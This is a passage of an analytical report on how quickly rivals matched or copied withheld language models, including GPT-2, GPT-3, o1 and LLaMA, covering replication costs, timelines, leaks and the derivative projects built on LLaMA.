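In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) reports that some of his models predicted test text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, but did worse after he trained them to follow instructions. He later fixed a bug in his evaluation, but the gap remained. He suspected that OpenAI had trained on much more data.

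That matters for misuse because a propagandist would probably want to train the model further. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and got text that was fairly consistent with each ideology. Perplexity and reader ratings measured before fine-tuning would not establish whether OpenGPT-2 was as good a starting point as GPT-2.

### How much time OpenAI gained

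OpenAI published the full GPT-2 weights 264 days, or 8.7 months, after announcing the model. If OpenGPT-2 counts as equivalent, people could download such a model after 189 days, or 6.2 months. The shorter estimate depends little on OpenGPT-2's quality, because OpenAI had by then released the 774-million-parameter model, which offered most of what the full model did for anyone who wanted convincing news stories. About six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay for people who wanted to download a model and generate text. Anyone who needed the original had to wait until November.

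A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the last one. OpenAI might have waited past November without the copies, so the release date is also an imperfect measure of its intentions.

The copiers also had a lot of help from OpenAI. Leahy estimated that its published code was about 80% of what he needed, and the students used its program for splitting text into tokens. So copying GPT-2 took six months when the copiers already had the paper, the smaller models and some of the code.

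The publicity gave people a reason to try. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth" and that "it was much cooler to do something scary". He had also initially assumed that the company was hoarding information out of greed. Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that OpenAI's policy wrongly assumed GPT-2 was hard to replicate. According to Gokaslan, Google had a commercial motive for providing computing power, because programmers had to tailor the code for large models to particular chips, and papers based on TPUs would encourage others to rent them. Google staff asked the students to release their model quietly, because they did not want news stories about the company giving out dangerous computing power.

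Other developers prolonged the six-month delay by holding back, and any of them might have shortened it by acting differently. Hugging Face trained a GPT-2 model but decided not to release a larger version before OpenAI did, partly because its staff felt that doing so would be unfair after they had borrowed so much from OpenAI. The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI overstated the risk of fake news but followed its lead out of respect. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard had trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model by June but did not publish it.

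*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI made some use of that time to improve detection. Its simple detector from May identified the full model's text with 74% to 93% accuracy, depending on how the user generated it, and the November detector reached about 95%. Six months was also far longer than Stability AI managed when it tried to release Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, since Solaiman notes that the weights leaked after 12 days.

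Computing power was the main obstacle for the students who copied GPT-2. Leahy thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did with the same chips, and Google was willing to donate the chips. GPT-3 took at least ten times as much computing to train, which made it much harder for students with donated hardware to copy.

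## When rivals match a withheld model on their own: GPT-3 and o1

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 but kept the weights private. It also withheld the smaller versions, though it had released those of GPT-2. With o1, in September 2024, OpenAI withheld the training method as well as the weights. Yet outsiders waited only about four months for a downloadable model comparable to o1, after waiting about two years for one close to GPT-3.

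### How a capability spreads without the weights

A rival may already be doing similar work. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, began training larger language models months before the GPT-3 paper, soon after the researcher Geoffrey Irving joined it from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving later helped build Gopher, probably the first model to outperform GPT-3. He told Ben Cottier, who was studying how models like GPT-3 had spread, that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". It is hard to tell how much DeepMind's existing project, the news of GPT-3's success and Irving's recent experience at OpenAI each contributed to Gopher.

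Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, rank publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that did most to speed up its successors, ahead of donated computing power and free software. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, compares the effect of a breakthrough to that of the first four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister ran in 1954 and several other runners soon matched. After a breakthrough, other laboratories can justify spending more on the same goal.

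OpenAI tried to keep this effect small by writing a deliberately dull paper on GPT-3 and skipping the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For about six weeks, Google searches for the model's name stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak. Then people with early access to the API began posting examples on Twitter, including working code, and searches peaked in the week of 19 July. Such posts can show competitors what is worth copying even when the developer withholds the weights.

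Cottier estimated that OpenAI saved anyone replicating GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost by publishing its training settings. He was 90% confident that the true figure was between 1% and 20%. Several groups also built models like GPT-3 using code that NVIDIA had published for its 8.3-billion-parameter model in 2019, which drew heavily on GPT-2. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, dataset or smaller model fills a gap in what others know or own, until they can build the withheld model themselves.

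Staff who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out. Some of the people who made GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. One commenter on Cottier's study guessed that the new company had privately matched GPT-3 within about six months, though Anthropic published no such model at the time. Epoch AI points out that researchers move from leading companies to smaller ones and back, so the leaders also learn from their followers.

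### The models that matched GPT-3

By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 models he counted as "GPT-3-like", including GPT-3 itself. Each had to be the same general kind of text predictor as GPT-3 and to have used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, about a third of GPT-3's total. Cottier acknowledges in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, an earlier part of his study, that this is a flawed measure of ability, because a developer can waste any amount of computing.

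Most of these developers matched GPT-3 rather than replicating it. Researchers get little credit for an exact copy, so they made their models larger, changed the design or trained them mainly on another language. The table shows the main models, along with GPT-NeoX-20B, which was too small to count as a match. Several completion dates are estimates.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Announced | Who could get the weights |
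|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 | May 2020 | Nobody outside |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 | June 2021 | August 2021 | Nobody outside |
| PaLM | Google | Late 2021 | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Approved researchers |
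| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | Anyone |

DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gopher beat the best previous results on 100 tasks, 81% of those DeepMind tested, in a comparison that included GPT-3. But DeepMind did not publish the Gopher paper for another year. Irving said the company had kept the model's weights, code and data private to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier suspected that it had delayed the paper for the same reason.

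The lag between GPT-3 and Gopher therefore depends on which dates are compared. The announcements were about 18 months apart, and the models were finished about 14 months apart if Cottier is right that OpenAI had finished GPT-3 by October 2019. The seven-month figure runs from GPT-3's announcement to Gopher's completion. It is the most useful of the three for judging how quickly a rival could respond to the news, but nobody following public announcements in 2021 could have calculated it.

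The wait for weights was much longer. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models built between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, none of which had widely available weights. Twenty-three months after the GPT-3 paper, in May 2022, Meta shared OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, with approved researchers. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people could qualify for access, while the core teams that built the models in his study had 73 members in total.

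He counted OPT-175B as a successful replication because it had the same design as GPT-3 and scored within about 2% of it on average across 14 tests. He called the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary and said he chose it partly because Meta described the two models as comparable. In January 2023 he added a note conceding that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall, but he left the original figures unchanged for lack of time.

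Outsiders waited 23 months for a model in GPT-3's class, and longer for an equal. On 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after the paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. A strong candidate arrived after about 33 months, when LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023. By the standard used for GPT-2, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights delayed public access to them, or to a good substitute, by two to three years rather than six months.

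People who wanted only the model's answers waited much less, because OpenAI began admitting users to its API in June 2020.

### What a copy of GPT-3 cost

Computing power was the main barrier to replicating GPT-3, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that a typical GPT-3-like project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, and less than a million dollars on collecting the raw text. His estimates for GPT-3 and Meta's copy show that the price fell quickly.

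| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (90% interval $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips explain much of the difference. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, while Meta used the newer A100, which cost about the same to rent but could do 2.5 times as many operations per second. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' top speed, compared with 21% for OpenAI, perhaps because the A100's larger memory made it easier to spread a large model across many chips. Together, the two improvements give a factor of about 5.6, out of a total fall of about seven. Cottier warned, however, that developers may not all measure the percentage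 of top speed in the same way.

The price also depends on who is paying. Cottier modelled the total computing budget *B* as

$$B = \frac{C \times p \times f \times K}{U}$$

where *C* is the number of operations in the final training run and *p* is the standard rental price per operation, assuming the chips run at top speed. The developer pays a fraction *f* of that price, uses *K* times as much computing in total as in the final run, and achieves a share *U* of the chips' top speed.

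For a model of GPT-3's size on rented A100s, *C* × *p* is about $816,000. Cottier's example of a leading laboratory owns its chips (*f* = 0.3), needs few trials (*K* = 2) and runs efficiently (*U* = 0.5), so it would spend about $980,000. A less experienced group with a one-year rental discount (*f* = 0.63), more failures (*K* = 5) and less efficient code (*U* = 0.3) would spend about $8.6 million. Cottier thought four people with two years of relevant experience could build such a model with around $10 million, but they would be unlikely to have the money unless a large company employed them or a sponsor paid.

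Better methods would have reduced the cost further. In March 2022 DeepMind published a formula that predicts a model's average error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training text:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted error of 2.00 and a total of 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters could reach the same error with a third of the computing, 1.05 × 10²³ operations, by training on 1.17 trillion tokens. The smaller model would also be much easier to run. Two models with the same predicted error may still perform differently on particular tasks. The formula for predicting error came too late for Meta to use on OPT-175B, which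 it had finished training in January.

### EleutherAI and the push for openness

Connor Leahy, whose copy of GPT-2 had turned out poorly, also took part in the first open attempt to replicate GPT-3. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that set out to build and publish an equivalent. The group started with the Google programme that had lent Leahy chips in 2019, but the programme didn't provide enough computing power for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then offered free chips because it wanted somebody to test its hardware.

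Even with CoreWeave's chips, EleutherAI did not have enough hardware to replicate GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B, which it released in February 2022, had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and performed clearly worse. Sid Black, the model's main developer, thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the hardware. Cottier thought this was optimistic because a larger training run would probably have caused problems new to the team, but he still put the chance above 20%.

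Missing code and data also slowed the volunteers down. Cottier guessed that they would have finished two months earlier if OpenAI had published its training code, whereas Meta's professional engineers would have saved only two weeks. He estimated that having to assemble a dataset caused a delay of about four weeks. EleutherAI published that dataset, called the Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

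As with GPT-2, people built open substitutes for GPT-3 partly because OpenAI had withheld its weights, and those substitutes ended the delay. Meta's researchers complained in their OPT-175B paper that restricted access had made it hard to study how large language models work and to reduce their biases. BigScience, an open collaboration started by the company Hugging Face, gave a similar reason for building BLOOM. French state research agencies provided about €3 million worth of computing for that project.

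### How much sooner rivals built their models because of GPT-3

These dates do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had kept quiet about GPT-3. When a reader asked Cottier how much the release had sped up other projects, his best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 had accelerated DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

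He started by estimating, in three ways, when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. The first was to extend trends in the computing used to train earlier models until they reached GPT-3's level. Depending on which models he included, the trends reached that level between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3 appeared, and his weighted average was about 25 months.

But an average trend is a poor guide to the most expensive model of its day, and developers often used ten times more computing than the trend suggested. His second method therefore asked when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computing, which gave a delay of only two months. The third was the opinion of an unnamed researcher, who thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave the three methods weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

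$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

He then used his judgement to cut the estimate from 11 months to six. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. He also thought that the trends did not reflect the growing interest in language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans.

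The result is therefore an informed guess. The 11-month figure is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on trends that Cottier extended by eye on a chart and 20% on one researcher's offhand comment. He lowered it to six months using his own judgement and short comments from three researchers, including the comment already counted in the average. Cottier gave the same six months, with the same interval, as the time anybody else would have taken to discover a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published its papers. He based that second figure on the first, so it is not independent confirmation.

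Some other evidence suggests that no rival was close. No one announced a comparable model until May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, when the South Korean company Naver presented HyperCLOVA. Such a project takes less than a year, so the teams that built comparable models probably started after hearing of GPT-3. However, DeepMind had a better model for a year without telling the public, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody had one.

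A senior member of OpenAI told Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper for months and had worried throughout that someone else would publish first, which would have hurt the company. Cottier estimated that the paper could have come out four months sooner. If rivals were responding to news of GPT-3, the delay probably slowed them too.

The estimate concerns the decision to reveal GPT-3, since neither DeepMind nor Google ever had its weights. Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the paper from that of the publicity in July, or from what employees of different companies may have told each other in private. He did conclude that both companies already had the chips, data and engineers they needed, and that they had been held back by not realizing how useful such a model would be, which an announcement alone could show them.

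### What OpenAI revealed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published test results for both in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, on its first attempt, compared with 45% for o1-preview and 9% for GPT-4o, its previous leading model. On graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 51%.

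The announcement only outlined the method. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before giving an answer. Two charts showed the model's accuracy rising steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer. Competitors could learn from these that the approach worked and that further investment would probably improve the results. The post did not explain how OpenAI had chosen the problems, scored the answers or kept the training stable. The safety report on the finished model, which OpenAI (2024) published in December, opened with an equally general description of the training.

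OpenAI also hid most of o1's reasoning. It published complete examples from the preview for a few problems, but ordinary users saw only a model-written summary. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that customers had to pay for hidden text they couldn't read. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding it, including that it might want to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage.

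Other companies soon had reasoning models of their own.

| Model | Developer | Date | Published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 2024 | No |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba's Qwen team | November 2024 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | No |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | No |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | Yes |

The first two appeared less than three months after o1-preview. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025), Moonshot claimed that its model matched or exceeded leading models such as o1 and R1. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, as the blogger morluto notes in *You could have trained the Kimi K1.5*. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek could have built its model by studying the other's finished model, so at least two teams had found a method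 that worked within 130 days of OpenAI's announcement.

How close these models came to o1 depends on the test, but R1 was close enough to limit the effect of withholding the weights. If OpenAI had published the preview's weights in September, people would have had a downloadable reasoning model of that standard about four months earlier. The head start would have been shorter for anyone who found Qwen's model good enough.

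### Had the work already started?

Researchers at several laboratories had pursued the idea for years. Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with the kind of learning behind AlphaGo "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". AlphaGo was DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and it improved partly by playing against itself. Sequoia is an investment firm promoting a podcast, and its wording is loose, but the research record supports the claim. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it would later use for R1.

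The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that had worked on Grover, released the Tülu 3 models in November 2024. One stage of their training used "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which rewards the model only when a program can confirm that its answer is correct. The launch post, *Tülu 3*, relates the technique to earlier academic work such as VinePPO and Quiet-STaR and does not present it as an attempt to copy o1. Tülu 3 also involved large new datasets and several other training stages, which would have been hard to complete in the ten weeks between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and the release. However, the team could have added the reinforcement learning late, and Tülu 3 did not produce the long reasoning that made o1 unusual. It is good evidence that other people already had this kind of reward in mind, but not that they were about to build a model like o1.

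The timing of the releases suggests that the announcement also mattered. Five reasoning models came out in the four months after it, although their developers had been free to release one earlier. Moonshot had released a mathematics model in November and a visual reasoning model in December, so Kimi k1.5 was its third step in three months. This pace could fit a company that had just decided to make reasoning its priority, or one that was already well advanced and wanted some of the attention.

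The shortest reported response to o1 is a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of the announcement. Epoch AI's author had heard this and thought it didn't sound crazy. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. If the rumour is true, measuring by release date overstates the time Anthropic needed by about five months, and it may be misleading in the same way for other companies. OpenAI had also probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

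My reading of this evidence would be worthless as a number.

The most likely explanation is that several companies already had most of the components and prioritized them because of o1. Nobody appears to have made an estimate for o1 like Cottier's, so it is unknown how many months the announcement saved them.

### Why o1's rivals were faster

The contrast between 23 months for GPT-3 and four for o1 exaggerates the difference in difficulty. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after seven months and could have published its weights, as could Google, AI21 and the other companies that matched GPT-3 before Meta shared OPT-175B. The public waited so long partly because all of them withheld their weights, as OpenAI had. Alibaba and DeepSeek released the weights of their rivals to o1. Well-funded companies needed about seven months to build a rival to GPT-3 and two to four months to build one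 to o1.

Cost explains much of the remaining difference between the two cases. Matching GPT-3 meant pre-training a very large model from scratch. By late 2024, OpenAI's rivals already had strong base models trained for other purposes, so they could concentrate on reinforcement learning, a later and usually cheaper stage. They could also start a new attempt without repeating months of pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, including its base model, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If those figures are right, DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing for R1 as OpenAI did for o1, but still more than ten times as much as GPT-3 required.

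By 2024, many more companies could afford an amount of computing that only a few could afford in 2020, because chips had improved and investors had put far more money into the field. Cottier was 85% confident that every comparable model publicly produced in the two years after GPT-3 came from a company with an AI research team and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. By the time of o1, there were many such companies, and most had spent years training large models. They were also competing for customers, so no large AI company could ignore a jump from 9% to 74% on a mathematics test, whereas Google in 2020 had the means to build a GPT-3 but may not have considered it a priority.

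The basic method behind the new models, rewarding answers that a program can check, was also simple. OpenAI's announcement did not spell this out, but researchers who already knew reinforcement learning had a good idea of where to begin. Many companies could afford to search for the method o1's developers hid, whereas few people could afford to use the one the GPT-3 paper described openly. This suggests that keeping a method secret delays rivals only briefly when experiments are cheap and many skilled teams are looking, although two cases can't separate the effect of cost from that of competition.

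A case from biology offers only a partial check because, although the method was secret and the computing was cheap, the followers were academics. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind had described the general design, but not the exact architecture or training method. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team used that outline to build RoseTTAFold within seven months. On a measure of how closely a predicted shape fits the real one, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on the competition's proteins, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

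The academics trained their system for four weeks on 64 V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took about half as much computing as AlphaFold 2, but its figure implies a top speed of around 30 trillion operations a second for each chip. At the V100's advertised maximum of 125 trillion, the same calculation gives about twice AlphaFold 2's total. Either amount was tiny compared with the computing used for GPT-3, so a shortage of computing is unlikely to explain the whole ten-point gap. The details DeepMind had withheld probably explain some of it. DeepMind published them on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, so nobody can say how long the academics would have needed to close the gap without them.

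## Building on released weights: open models after LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many parameters, and could run on a single V100 chip. Size mattered to people who wanted a model of their own because, as Willison (2023) pointed out in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, models as large as GPT-3 usually need several A100 chips, which sold for at least $8,000 each.

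Meta's researchers got a small model to this level mainly by training it for much longer than usual. DeepMind had designed its formula of March 2022 to find the best model for a given training budget, and the formula suggested about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues cared more about the cost of running the model afterwards. They trained the two smaller models on a trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. For 13 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, DeepMind's formula gives

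$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(1.3 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 2.02$$

That is close to GPT-3's 2.00, using about a quarter of the computing. But eleven months after DeepMind published the formula, open models were still well behind the leaders. Touvron and colleagues named four that used public data (OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and GLM) and judged none competitive with Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test its formula.

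The LLaMA paper gave outsiders much more information than Connor Leahy had when he tried to copy GPT-2. It listed each source of training text and its share of the total. About 82% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and collections of books. It also gave the main training settings for each model, including the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments made during training and which Leahy had to guess.

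### Who gained from the release, and who from the leak

Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted a torrent (a file for peer-to-peer downloading) on the anonymous forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications. Somebody also proposed adding a download link to Meta's code repository. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would not give up its open research practices.

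The release and the leak helped different people. University teams built the best-known derivatives, and they could probably have done so without the leak, because academics could apply for access from February. People without a research post, including anyone planning misuse, mostly got access through the leak. Law-abiding companies gained little from either, because they still couldn't build products on LLaMA.

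The leak was also a likely consequence of the restricted release. Meta sent complete copies of the weights to people it could not supervise, and a leak required only one of them to share the files. A developer considering this kind of release should therefore include the chance of a leak when estimating its effects.

### How a Stanford team made Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 13 March, 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. LLaMA was only a base model, and the Alpaca team wanted a model that would follow instructions like text-davinci-003, which OpenAI sold through its API. They made it in three steps.

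1. They took 175 instructions with answers, all written by people, from an earlier research project.
2. They showed text-davinci-003 some of these as examples and asked it to produce more. This gave them 52,000 different instructions with answers, for less than $500, or about one cent each.
3. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the new examples. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

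The team's five student members then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. Similar answers to everyday requests also do not prove that the two models had similar abilities.

Pre-training the same LLaMA model had taken Meta 82,432 chip-hours, about 3,400 times the 24 that Alpaca needed. At the price Taori and colleagues paid, it would have cost at most about $345,000. All four LLaMA models together took 1.77 million chip-hours, or up to $7.4 million at the same price. The whole project cost several times more, because Meta used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop the models.

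As with DeepSeek-V3, most of LLaMA's ability was already in the base model. When Touvron and colleagues tested the largest LLaMA on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, it scored 63.4% before any instruction training and 68.9% after a brief round of it.

Taori and colleagues said that a university faced two obstacles to building a good instruction-following model: finding a strong base model and finding good examples to train it on. Meta's LLaMA removed the first obstacle, and OpenAI's API removed the second. Without LLaMA, the team could have trained an older base model on the same 52,000 examples and got a worse result. Others were already doing something similar, including Together, a company that rents out computing for AI, which had a chatbot built on GPT-NeoX-20B.

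The team published its data and training recipe but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. It acknowledged that the recipe would show people, including bad actors, what was feasible. It argued that once the recipe was out, releasing everything else would add little risk because the method was so simple. That argument holds only for people who already have LLaMA, because the recipe is of little use without it or a comparable base model.

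### Other projects that needed the weights

Students and professors from several universities, working as LMSYS, released a larger chatbot, Vicuna, on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a website. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. The team extended Alpaca's training scripts to handle longer conversations, so Vicuna depended on a LLaMA derivative as well as on LLaMA itself.

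LMSYS asked GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". In a separate comparison graded the same way, Vicuna scored 694 and the original LLaMA 513, so fine-tuning made the answers seem much more useful.

The next obstacle was hardware. Fine-tuning LLaMA's largest version in the ordinary way takes more than 780 gigabytes of chip memory, about 12 bytes for each parameter. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reduced this to less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional chip. They stored each original weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and left these weights unchanged during training. They trained only a small set of additional numbers, called adapters. If *X* is the input to one layer of the network and *W* holds that layer's original weights, the output is

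$$Y = XW + sXL_1L_2$$

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the adapters and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. The saving comes from their shape. A square *W* in the largest LLaMA has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If *L*₁ has 8 columns and *L*₂ has 8 rows, the two together contain 131,072 numbers, only 0.2% as many.

Dettmers and colleagues released the resulting chatbots, named Guanaco, in May. The largest took 24 hours to train on one chip and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on Vicuna's questions, although the researchers warned that such chatbot tests were not trustworthy. Their method, QLoRA, also works on models unrelated to LLaMA, including Google's T5, but LLaMA was a much stronger model to apply it to. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes QLoRA as a standard technique among LLaMA's users.

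On 10 March, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, published the first version of llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary computer. Its main goal was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit weights (Gerganov, 2023, *llama.cpp*). At that precision, the 7-billion-parameter model took up 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter model just under 8. Willison had both running on his laptop by the next morning.

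Over the next few days, people got the smallest model running on phones and on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison recorded one phone taking 26 seconds per token and, a day later, an older phone taking only one second. Gerganov had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. He evidently had the skill to do the same for another language model before LLaMA came out, but the older models gave him less reason to.

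### Projects that needed only the paper

Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco all inherited LLaMA's ban on commercial use. Together gave this restriction as its reason for starting RedPajama, an attempt to reproduce LLaMA from scratch and let anyone use the result. Together and its partners, mostly academic groups, released 1.2 trillion tokens of training data on 17 April, 52 days after Meta announced LLaMA. They had collected text from the seven kinds of source in the LLaMA paper and adjusted their filters until each contributed roughly as much as Meta had reported.

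The model took longer, and Together's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) announced the finished version on 6 June. The team trained it on 3,072 V100 chips in Summit, an American government supercomputer. A consortium that included EleutherAI had won the computing time in autumn 2022, months before LLaMA's release. *INCITE 2023 Award* puts the grant at 5.94 million chip-hours, enough to run 3,072 chips for about 80 days.

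Together and its partners would almost certainly have trained some large model in 2023 even without LLaMA, but LLaMA changed how they used their computing time. They followed LLaMA's list of training data but used the network design of Pythia, one of EleutherAI's own models.

Together's mid-training report, *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023), gives some idea of how much the data helped. At 300 billion tokens, the new model was about as good as Pythia, which EleutherAI had trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile. At 440 billion, it scored 0.416 on HELM, a collection of tests developed at Stanford, compared with Pythia's 0.400. The comparison at 300 billion probably favors Pythia, since its training was complete. Still, RedPajama seems to have gained less from better text than from longer training, which was one of the LLaMA paper's main lessons.

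The RedPajama team also used LLaMA's weights, but to compare LLaMA with its own model during training rather than as a starting point. It later tried to work out why its model was worse, and suspected this was partly because the older V100 chips could not use a number format suited to faster learning. Without the weights, the team would have had only the scores in Meta's paper to compare with.

Geng and Liu (2023), in *OpenLLaMA*, relied on the LLaMA paper indirectly, by training copies of LLaMA on RedPajama's data. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, dates their repository to 28 April, and by 3 May they had released a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 200 billion tokens. They later released 7- and 3-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, with a licence that allowed commercial use. They thanked Gautier Izacard, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, for discussions, so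 they may have had help beyond what was published.

| Project | First public version (2023) | What it needed from Meta | Reported cost or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 March | Weights | One programmer's work |
| Alpaca | 13 March | Weights | Under $600 |
| Vicuna | 30 March | Weights | About $300 for the 13-billion version |
| Guanaco | May | Weights | 24 hours on one chip for the largest |
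| RedPajama | 17 April for the data, 6 June for the finished 7-billion model | Paper | Time on 3,072 V100s, from a public grant |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 May | Paper, through RedPajama's data | Stability AI donated computing for a 13-billion version |

### Models that may have been coming anyway

Of the open models released after LLaMA, Pythia, MPT and Falcon are the most likely to have appeared without it, Pythia especially. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, its own dataset from 2020, for less than a third as long as Meta trained the smallest LLaMA. Together was already listing Pythia among the fully open models by 17 April.

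MPT came from the American company MosaicML, and Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Both had 7-billion-parameter versions available by 6 June, when Together published its comparison. On HELM, Falcon-7B and MPT-7B scored 1.3 points higher than RedPajama and LLaMA-7B scored 4 points higher, which put the two newer models about 2.7 points behind LLaMA. In Together's April report, LLaMA-7B was 6.5 points ahead of Pythia, so if the two sets of scores are comparable, Falcon and MPT had closed more than half of that gap.

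The developers of MPT and Falcon didn't need LLaMA's weights to pre-train their models, but either could have learned from the LLaMA paper. By June, other developers had trained more than 100 models on data from RedPajama, which followed the paper's description of LLaMA's training data, so the paper could influence models that did not look like copies of LLaMA. It is therefore safer to call MPT and Falcon independent of the weights than independent of everything Meta published.

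### How much earlier people got the weights

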